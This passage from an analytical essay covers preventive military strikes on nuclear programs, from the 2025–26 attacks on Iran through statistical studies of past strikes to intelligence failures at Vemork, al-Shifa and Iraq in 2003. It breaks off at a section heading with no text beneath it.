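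The White House had an obvious interest in the larger estimates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director that August without publicly explaining why. Whatever the reason, an analyst assessing the next strike could easily have concluded that giving a low estimate was risky.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, while Washington was negotiating with Iran. They killed Khamenei and other leaders on the first day. On March 1 Trump said the strikes were necessary to remove an "imminent nuclear threat".

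His intelligence agencies did not support this. In written testimony of March 18, quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), Gabbard said that Iran had made "no efforts" since June to rebuild its enrichment capability and that cement blocked the entrances to the bombed underground sites. According to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026), she left this out when she spoke and said instead that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that she also said Iran still intended to rebuild. That intention falls short of an imminent threat, and she declined to say whether Iran had posed one.

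Iran did have the uranium and the expertise, so this was not a false positive like Iraq in 2003. If Gabbard's written testimony was right, the error was about how close the danger was. Nuclear weapons were only one of several reasons the administration gave for the war, so better intelligence might not have prevented it.

In May 2026 Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters that two months of war had not changed the American estimate of Iran's time to a bomb, meaning how long it would need to build a weapon once it decided to. Accounts of the figures conflict:

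| Account of the Reuters report | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ynet | 3 to 6 months | 9 months to a year | Unchanged |
| Iran Watch summary | 9 months | 1 year | Unchanged |
| Middle East Eye | 3 to 6 months | Unclear: "from about nine months to a year" | Unchanged |

Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gives the fullest version, including how many anonymous sources supplied each figure. The wording in Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) suggests how the confusion arose. Reuters gave "nine months to a year" as a range for the new estimate, but a hasty reader could mistake it for a change from nine months to a year. The June strikes added about six months to the estimate by Ynet's figures and three months by Iran Watch's.

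Both figures refer to the extra time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. That delay lasts until Iran repairs some of the damage, so the figures don't mean that Iran would have been back where it started by the end of 2025. A small setback is therefore more valuable than it sounds, provided that Iran doesn't rebuild.

The second war added nothing to the estimate partly because American forces concentrated on missiles, military industry and Iran's leaders. Israel bombed some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing facility, but few important nuclear targets remained that aircraft could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the program, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places American bombs couldn't reach.

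Iran also responded much more harshly than in 2025. It choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and struck data centers in the Gulf.

### Why the uranium matters more than the buildings

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025. Enriching uranium to that level takes about 99 percent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90 percent.

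In natural uranium, only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An ideal plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60 percent uranium-235, and only about 4 more to reach 90 percent.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units starting from natural uranium and fewer than 60 starting from 60 percent uranium. A hundred advanced centrifuges, each doing five units a year, would need almost ten years to make that amount from natural uranium but only about six weeks from 60 percent uranium. They would fit in a building small enough to hide. The 440 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs.

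CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* makes a similar comparison but assumes more centrifuges. It estimates that Iran might produce material for a bomb in one to three months if it can still get at its uranium, and would need at least six to twelve months if it can't. Iran would then still have to build the weapon. CSIS calls all such estimates highly speculative because they assume that Iran has thousands of centrifuges in storage.

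Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that the uranium no longer mattered because the strikes had destroyed the plant for turning it into metal. The Arms Control Association replied that Iran had already made small amounts of metal in a laboratory and could restore the process fairly quickly. Iran wouldn't need to make metal on an industrial scale to build a few bombs, which weakens Rubio's argument.

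Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening. By spring 2026, American officials were considering sending soldiers to seize it. Like an AI model's weights, the uranium took a long, expensive process to produce and is small enough to carry, but Iran can't copy it.

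### What the attackers lost when the inspectors left

Before the war, the IAEA was supposed to check uranium this highly enriched every month. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In July 2025 a new Iranian law barred cooperation with the agency until Iran received guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. In the autumn quarter of 2026 the agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which had not been bombed, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

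The strikes also prevented the IAEA from inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. As of November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

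Even before the attacks, the IAEA could not monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops. It had been unable to do so since February 2021, after Iran cut back its cooperation in response to Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. So nobody outside Iran knew how many spare centrifuges the country had. But the agency did know how much enriched uranium Iran had, and it could see the centrifuges that were running.

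Every later estimate is less reliable as a result. Iran's estimated time to a bomb was unchanged in May 2026, which could mean that Iran had done nothing or that its work had gone undetected. The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that its knowledge has gaps. In Bas and Coe's model, such gaps can cause a mistaken war as well as a surprise bomb.

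Iran has an argument for keeping inspectors out, though a self-serving one. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets. But without inspections, Iran can't show that it has stopped, even if it has.

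### Delay or acceleration

The attacks physically set back Iran's program. In August 2026 satellite images showed no resumed enrichment, no attempt to retrieve the uranium and no clear rebuilding of the workshops that made centrifuges. Killing scientists may have delayed Iran for longer than the American estimates suggest. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* stresses how hard it is to replace people with experience running centrifuges or handling uranium gas. Still, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought in August that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps substantially less.

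The clearest construction is at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz where Iran said in 2020 that it was building a centrifuge factory. Work there continued after the June 2025 strikes. Iran may intend to enrich uranium there. It chose the site and started digging years before the attacks, so they can't have caused the project, though they have probably made it more attractive.

The political signs mostly point toward a bomb. Khamenei, who suspended the weapons program and issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead, and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November a senior general said that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according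 to Goldberg's *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (2026). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* described a broader shift toward supporting them.

Iran can talk this way without acting on it, and may be doing so to bargain or to discourage another attack. Its parliament also considered leaving the treaty in June 2025 and then chose the milder law on inspections. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it was still committed to its safeguards obligations and would resume them when conditions allowed, though a government that had decided to build a bomb in secret might say the same.

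Trump has meanwhile kept threatening to attack. In early November he said American forces "might have to go after" Pickaxe Mountain (Cook, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*, 2026). At the end of the month he named it again as a target but said a deal was still possible. On December 7 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged sites and that the country's leader had not authorized talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

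If Israel was right in 2025 that Iran was building a bomb, the strikes may have delayed it by at least eighteen months. If the American agencies were right that Iran was not building one, the strikes had nothing to delay, and the attackers have killed the leader who was holding the program back and lost track of enough uranium for ten weapons.

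## Statistical comparisons of strikes on nuclear programs

The strikes on Osirak, Al Kibar and Iran and the Stuxnet sabotage are the best-known attacks on nuclear programs, but they may not be typical. In 2007, after Israel bombed Al Kibar, the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting the other cases to learn why governments attack nuclear programs and whether the attacks work.

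### Finding the cases

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every attack between 1941 and 2000 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack if a state used force against facilities related to a weapons program to delay development of the bomb. They also included attacks that a government seriously considered but did not carry out, because a list of attacks alone would give little evidence about why other governments held back.

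The number of attacks depends on how one counts. Fuhrmann's chapter *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, based partly on this research, puts it at more than a dozen since 1941. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the second article by Kreps and Fuhrmann, covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, of which probably only Al Kibar came after 2000. Many of the 16 were repeated raids on the same target. The attacks on countries without the bomb that Fuhrmann's chapter describes can be grouped into eight episodes, five of them against Iraq.

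Stricter definitions leave even fewer cases. The Belfer Center brief on strikes counts arguably three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear program: the Allied operations against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, the strike on Osirak, and the strike on Al Kibar. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only the last two as peacetime strikes.

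Near-attacks are about as common as attacks. Fuhrmann names seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other, which did not yet have the bomb, but held back. President Kennedy's advisers discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons against China's program. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear site. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute.

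### What predicts an attack

In the 2010 study, a government was more likely to attack a nuclear program, or to consider doing so, if the two countries had fought each other, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann attributes these patterns to fear. A government that has been at war with a country can more easily imagine that country using the bomb against it, and it trusts a dictator less than a leader who answers to a parliament. He argues that Israel left Algeria's nuclear program alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

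The link between past violent conflict and attacks on nuclear programs is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of about 1. If the model is logistic, as is usual for rare events, violent conflict would multiply the odds of an attack by about 17, with a 95 percent range from about 2 to more than 120. The rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the list of cases is right.

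Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded in a 2009 version of the paper that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deters attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the history in Fuhrmann's own chapter, where fear of a wider war helped keep the United States from attacking the nuclear programs of China and North Korea, and India worried about condemnation. He notes there that many such factors were statistically insignificant. With so few attacks, a real deterrent effect could easily go undetected. A government that fears retaliation enough may also never seriously consider an attack, so researchers would have no near-attack to find.

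The only attack in Fuhrmann's chapter on a country that already had nuclear weapons is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war, and the missiles missed by a wide margin. The finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers therefore comes almost entirely from targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor guide to what the United States or China would risk.

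In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and an attack would probably not work. Israel and Iran fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. This sequence fits the finding that violent conflict between two states makes a strike more likely, but it fits less well with the idea that governments hold back when the odds of success are poor.

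Findings differ on when in a nuclear program's life an attack is most likely. The Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project on foreign policy, reports that the risk of being attacked grows as a state gets closer to having a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. The Belfer Center brief finds that attackers have hit states suspected of working toward a bomb before those states reached the nuclear threshold. Both findings can be right, because the first covers all military conflict, including fights over territory, while the second covers only strikes on nuclear sites.

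### Whether the attacks caused delay

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann assessed whether each attack delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, including through indirect effects such as foreign suppliers backing out. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

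*Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter 2006), a survey written for the US Army War College, is more skeptical and finds limited strikes generally ineffective. It also covers chemical and biological programs, but many of its cases are the same as Fuhrmann's. The table lists the damage in Fuhrmann's eight episodes alongside reasons to doubt how much time the attackers gained, several of which come from Reiter.

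| Attack | Damage | Why the delay is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Allies on heavy water production in Norway, 1942–44 | Months of lost output; saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water | Germany was probably never close to a bomb |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Minor | Israel destroyed the reactor the next year |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Reactor destroyed | It was badly suited to making plutonium |
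| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | Varied from raid to raid | Iraq was bombing economic targets in general |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Heavy at some known sites | Most nuclear sites escaped, but inspectors dismantled the program after the war |
| United States on Iraq's Zaafaraniyah plant, 1993 | Enrichment equipment | The program was already dormant |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | One plant with machine tools | The program was still dormant |
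| Israel on Al Kibar, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | Nobody found a plant to extract the plutonium |

Experts can describe the same raid differently. Fuhrmann writes that the 1993 missile strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods, while Reiter counts it as an attack on a program Iraq had already stopped. Fuhrmann attributes the poor results of 1991 partly to bombs that missed. Reiter says that the bombs generally landed where they were aimed, but that the coalition didn't know what to bomb. He quotes a US government audit that found the air campaign "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets".

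The studies disagree more deeply about early strikes. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks which delayed a program came well before a bomb was imminent, which is also when international law gives an attack the least support. Reiter draws nearly the opposite lesson: a country far from a bomb has little progress to lose, so the attacker faces the full political consequences and gains almost nothing. Kreps and Fuhrmann give more weight to what the attack destroyed, while Reiter gives more to what the target would have achieved without it. Reiter's comparison is the one an attacker should care about, though it is harder to make.

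More recently, Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025, across nine national nuclear programs, in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep weapons from an adversary. They conclude in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* that such attacks may delay a program, are unlikely to end it, and could make the government want the bomb more. Their definition is broad enough to include the Allied and Soviet capture of German scientists in the 1940s, which was partly recruitment, so the total is little help in judging what assassination achieves.

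Singh (2021), in *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, also expects force to fail against an advanced program and possibly to increase the incentive to build a bomb, but his argument covers only Iran. No study since 2020 seems to measure, across all the cases, how hard the targets worked on a bomb afterward.

### Delay, will and visibility

Such a study would have to separate three effects of an attack that people often confuse. The first is physical delay, which is the time a country needs to replace what was destroyed. The second is the change in its will to build, meaning how much money and talent its government will commit to a bomb and how much risk it will accept. The third is the change in visibility, meaning how much of the work outsiders can see. These effects do not necessarily favor the attacker.

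The bombing of Iraq in 1991 left most of its nuclear program standing, so it caused little physical delay. But Iraq had lost the war, and it then faced sanctions and inspectors with sweeping powers. Saddam gave up the program, and outsiders could see far more of Iraq than before. Anyone who looked only at the final result would wrongly attribute it to the bombing.

A strike can set a nuclear program back two years and still bring the bomb closer. In a hypothetical case, a country in 2030 has a small, low-priority weapons program with ten years of work left at its current pace. A rival bombs it and destroys equipment that would take two years to replace at that pace. The frightened government then doubles the pace, expels the inspectors and moves the work underground. At double the pace, the twelve years of work take six, so the country gets the bomb in 2036 instead of 2040.

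| | No strike | Strike, same pace | Strike, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work left in 2030, at the old pace | 10 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Time needed | 10 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| Bomb ready | 2040 | 2042 | 2036 |
| What the attacker expects | 2040 | 2042 | 2042 |

If an attacker believes a strike has delayed a rival's bomb by two years when it has actually sped the program up by four, the bomb will arrive six years earlier than the attacker expects. The Belfer Center brief warns of this kind of false sense of security.

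More generally, if W years of work remain, a strike adds D years, and the government then works m times as fast, the bomb takes (W + D)/m years instead of W. The strike brings the bomb closer whenever

m > 1 + D/W.

In the example, working just over 20 percent faster would cancel the delay. If the program had been one year from a bomb, the government would have had to work more than three times as fast. What happens to a young program therefore depends mostly on the government's will, which can also collapse. This may be why Iraq and Syria responded so differently to early strikes. The formula overstates how easily a government can recover, because doubling a budget rarely doubles the pace. Iraq spent far more after 1981 and still had no bomb ten years later.

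If the suspicion was wrong and the target had no nuclear weapons program, any attack that persuades its government to start one brings it closer to a bomb, however much the attack destroys.

Attackers can try to preserve the delay by striking again. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, expected Iran to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites after an attack, and thought further strikes and covert action might be necessary for years. But the attacker has to find the new sites first, which is harder if it loses the inspectors' reports after an attack, as happened in Iran.

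An attack may also affect whether other countries want nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) suggests that other governments will compare Iran with North Korea, which has the bomb and has so far avoided attack, and will notice that Iran was negotiating both times it was bombed. If one of them builds a weapon for that reason, the strikes would still count as a success in a study of delay in Iran.

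### Why the record gives no reliable success rate

The two peacetime strikes, on Osirak and Al Kibar, are too few to give a useful success rate. Both can be counted as successes, though that is generous for Osirak. But even if such strikes worked only 22 percent of the time, two out of two would succeed about one time in twenty, so the record is compatible with almost any success rate above 22 percent. Adding the wartime raids helps less than their number suggests, because many of them hit Iraq, and each attack there changed how Iraq prepared for the next.

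Past strikes are also a biased sample because governments choose their targets. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main site, which made them attractive targets. The US Air Force opposed striking North Korea in 1993 partly because there might be important sites it didn't know about. That strike never happened, so the data omit a case that might have failed. Suppose strikes would succeed 80 percent of the time against ten easy programs and 20 percent of the time against ten hard ones. If governments attack eight of the easy programs and two of the hard ones, their average success rate will be 68 percent. A government that relied on this figure when planning to attack a hard program would overestimate its chances more than threefold.

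Selection can bias the evidence about strikes' effect on a government's will to pursue nuclear weapons in the other direction. Governments tend to attack the leaders they fear most, and those leaders may also be the most likely to persist regardless. If Saddam would have expanded his program anyway, it is wrong to blame the raid on Osirak for the expansion. The simple comparison therefore probably overstates how effective strikes are at physical destruction and may understate how effective they are at changing leaders' minds. Nobody knows how large either error is.

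Iran is an important addition to these comparisons because it had many sites and its own experts. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected it could rebuild fairly quickly after a strike. It has not visibly done so, but how a researcher should score the strikes depends on whether Iran is unable to rebuild, waiting for a safer moment or rebuilding in secret.

Older cases have the same problem, since historians often have to judge a program's progress from intelligence estimates. In July 1949, as Reiter recounts, the CIA thought the Soviet Union could not build a nuclear weapon before mid-1951. The Soviets tested one the next month. That error of nearly two years is larger than many of the delays these studies try to measure.

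## Attacks and near-attacks based on wrong intelligence

The CIA underestimated the Soviet nuclear program in 1949. Governments have also made the opposite mistake, attacking a country because they thought its weapons program was larger or closer to success than it was, or because they believed in a program that did not exist.

### Vemork, 1942–44

Germany seemed well placed to build an atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. It also had the uranium mines of the Sudetenland, taken from Czechoslovakia that October. In 1940 it occupied Norway, including Vemork, the only plant in the world that made heavy water in quantity. With heavy water, a reactor can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. When the Germans ordered the plant to make more, British scientists suspected that Germany was working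 on a bomb.

The first sabotage mission failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed in Norway and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos got into the plant and blew up the cells that produced heavy water, destroying about 500 kilograms of it without killing anyone. The Germans were producing it again within months. American bombers attacked that November, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians and mostly missing the equipment, which was in a basement, but the Germans then decided to move their stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians. The saboteurs had asked their superiors in London beforehand whether the operation was worth the harm it would do, and were told to go ahead.

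By then Germany had not tried to build a bomb for two years. In early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and given up control of the research. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer approved modest funds, mainly for a reactor.

By early 1944, British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted firmer proof and sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. In April 1945, in a cave at Haigerloch, the team found Germany's most advanced reactor, which had never sustained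 a chain reaction.

The sabotage probably delayed the German reactor. Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German teams, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for their failure to get one running. But even with a working reactor in 1945, Germany would have been years from a weapon.

The attacks were still a reasonable gamble. Britain was already at war with Germany, so sabotage could not start a war, and C in the strike threshold was small. L was enormous because a German bomb would have been a catastrophe.

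The overestimate also had a much larger effect than the raids. Many scientists joined the American project mainly because they feared a German bomb, and the project continued after that fear had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone else left.

### Al-Shifa, 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The Clinton administration said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of the nerve agent VX. So the strike on the factory was partly retaliation and partly an attempt to keep bin Laden from getting a chemical weapon.

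The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, an ingredient in a method of making VX that American officials associated with Iraq. The strike was justified only if the agent had taken the soil where he said he did, the laboratory had identified the chemical correctly, the chemical had come from the factory, and bin Laden had some connection to the factory.

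Critics soon challenged all of this. Chemists suggested that the laboratory could have confused EMPTA with traces of a similar pesticide. Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, found no EMPTA in samples from the site, but he was working for the owner's lawyers and the samples were taken after the attack. The US government never published its own results. When officials chose the target, they didn't know that a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory five months earlier. The Treasury froze his bank accounts after the strike and released them in 1999 after he sued.

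Officials also said at first that the factory made no medicines, but it made a large share of Sudan's, and the United Nations had approved a shipment of its veterinary drugs to Iraq. The mistake showed how little the attackers knew about the factory, though it could still have been making poison as well.

Michael Barletta, a weapons researcher, reviewed the public evidence in *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan* (1998). He thought that someone might once have stored or moved a little of the chemical at the factory, but that the factory had probably played no part in making weapons. Several senior officials still defended the strike to the 9/11 Commission, but the commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. It also thought that the weak evidence about al-Shifa had probably helped make the government more reluctant to use force against bin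 Laden later. If so, this false positive made it harder to act on a true warning, and may have made a false negative more likely.

### Iraq, 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, inspectors found a very large program that had brought Iraq much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. Analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. They took these errors as a warning about Iraqi deception, and for the next decade they expected Saddam Hussein to restart his weapons programs.

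Analysts saw no firm evidence that he had. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make material for a bomb, but could not say whether it had begun. After Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, they had even less information. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps toward a bomb.

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and with high confidence that it had biological and chemical weapons, including perhaps 500 tons of chemical agents. The CIA released a public version a week before the vote. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared it with the declassified parts of the original and found that the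 public version left out many of the dissents and doubts.

President Bush later appointed an inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb. In its letter to him, the WMD Commission (2005) called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study* of Iraq explains how the agencies reached those judgments, and the table summarizes the most important evidence.

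| Evidence | The suspicion in 2002 | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes | Parts for centrifuges | Almost certainly bodies for artillery rockets |
| Documents about uranium from Niger | Iraq was trying to buy uranium | Crude forgeries |
| An informant's reports of laboratories on trucks | Mobile biological weapons plants | Inventions |
| Tanker trucks at ammunition depots | Shipments of newly made chemical weapons | No such weapons, and innocent explanations for the traffic |
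| More chlorine production | Ingredients for chemical weapons | A national shortage of chlorine |

#### The tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of strong aluminum-alloy tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets, and the State Department's analysts and the IAEA agreed. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

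The Army's experts on conventional weapons could have resolved the question, but they told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. In fact, at least 14 other countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had made rockets from the same alloy. The Army's two rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The CIA was not expert in rockets, and it became more confident because the Army's experts agreed with it.

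A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted even evidence against it as support.

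Iraq had puzzlingly asked for the tubes to be made more precisely than its rockets seemed to need. Investigators later learned that its engineers were trying to fix inaccurate rockets. They feared their boss, who demanded quick results, so they tightened the specifications instead of finding the cause. American analysts could hardly have guessed that, but the tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Centrifuges made from them would have been inferior, and Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

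All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. This was true, but it was weak evidence of what Iraq meant to do with them. A rival's purchases of advanced chips are ambiguous in the same way.

#### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi engineer in Germany whose American code name was Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from him. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let the Americans interview him. The American officers who distributed his reports thought checking them was the analysts' job.

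There were several warnings that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used, but analysts thought it might be a temporary structure built to fool them. In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. According to a senior CIA officer, a German official said that autumn that meeting Curveball would be a waste of time because he was "crazy" and might be making things up. The German service still officially stood by him, and CIA analysts found his technical detail convincing.

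On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council. He had spent days removing doubtful material from his speech, but nobody had told him about the problems with Curveball. He also used claims from a second informant, whom military intelligence had declared a fabricator in May 2002. Those claims were still in circulation because military intelligence had issued a warning about the man but had not withdrawn his report.

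American officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall, and travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants. He had wanted asylum, and in 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up and said he had hoped to bring down Saddam.

#### Why an innocent Iraq looked guilty

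The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, published its main report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and that any sizable biological weapons work had ended by 1996. Saddam still hoped to resume some weapons programs once the UN lifted its sanctions, so American analysts were partly right about his intentions, but he had no such weapons and was not making any.

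Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly, which made it very hard to prove that they were gone. It had first tried to hide them from UN inspectors. When the inspections were tougher than expected, its leaders panicked and got rid of much of what they had hidden, along with the evidence, according to passages from a CIA review that Time quotes. Inspectors then found gaps between what Iraq had once made and what it could account for, and analysts took these gaps for hidden stockpiles.

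In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, Saddam's former weapons chief, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted much more about its past weapons work. These disclosures were mostly honest, but they also proved that Iraq had been lying for four years. In a 16-page review, CIA officials conceded that Iraq's clumsy but genuine moves toward openness had looked like more proof of concealment. They also wrote that analysts had spent too little time asking whether Iraq had changed (reproduced in PJ Media 2012). According to Pincus (2012), the review first became public in 2012, long after it could have informed the decision about the war.

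Saddam also had reasons to leave the question open. Duelfer found that he worried about Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, and didn't want it to know how weak he was. Letting Iran think he was dangerous made it harder to convince Washington that he was harmless. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he also thought American intelligence was better than it was, which contributed to his misjudgment of what the United States would do.

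Better spies might not have helped much. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop the programs. Duelfer's team found generals and senior defense officials who believed Iraq had a plan to use chemical weapons, though they knew nothing about it themselves. An American agent among them could have honestly reported that the weapons existed.

#### Two diagnoses

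Silberman and Robb blamed poor tradecraft (the methods intelligence officers use to check sources and test conclusions). They accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Saddam, but objected that analysts had turned the suspicion into a presumption and then demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who also reviewed the Iraq intelligence failure for the CIA, thought the official inquiries overstated what better methods could achieve. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that such methods would have made analysts less certain but probably would not have led them to the right answer. Given Saddam's record, it was more plausible that he was hiding weapons than that he wasn't, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed he was. Jervis thought analysts should have said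 that they were relying on this general plausibility and had little direct evidence.

Jervis seems right about the overall conclusion, but his argument is weaker for the tubes. Anyone who compared them with Iraq's declared rockets would have seen that they matched. Without the tubes and Curveball, an honest estimate would have resembled the one from 2000, which described a dangerous government with no visible program.

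Such an estimate might not have prevented the war. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that in 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to treat even a 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda was getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. A government that applied this standard to Iraq would have attacked whether its analysts put the chance of a weapons program at 90 percent or 30 percent.

The two diagnoses agree that political pressure was not the main cause. The commission found no evidence of such pressure, and analysts told its staff that nobody had made them change a judgment. But a Department of Energy analyst admitted that his department, without having to be told, "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had not settled whether the White House had pushed too hard.

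### The Chinese ship, 2026

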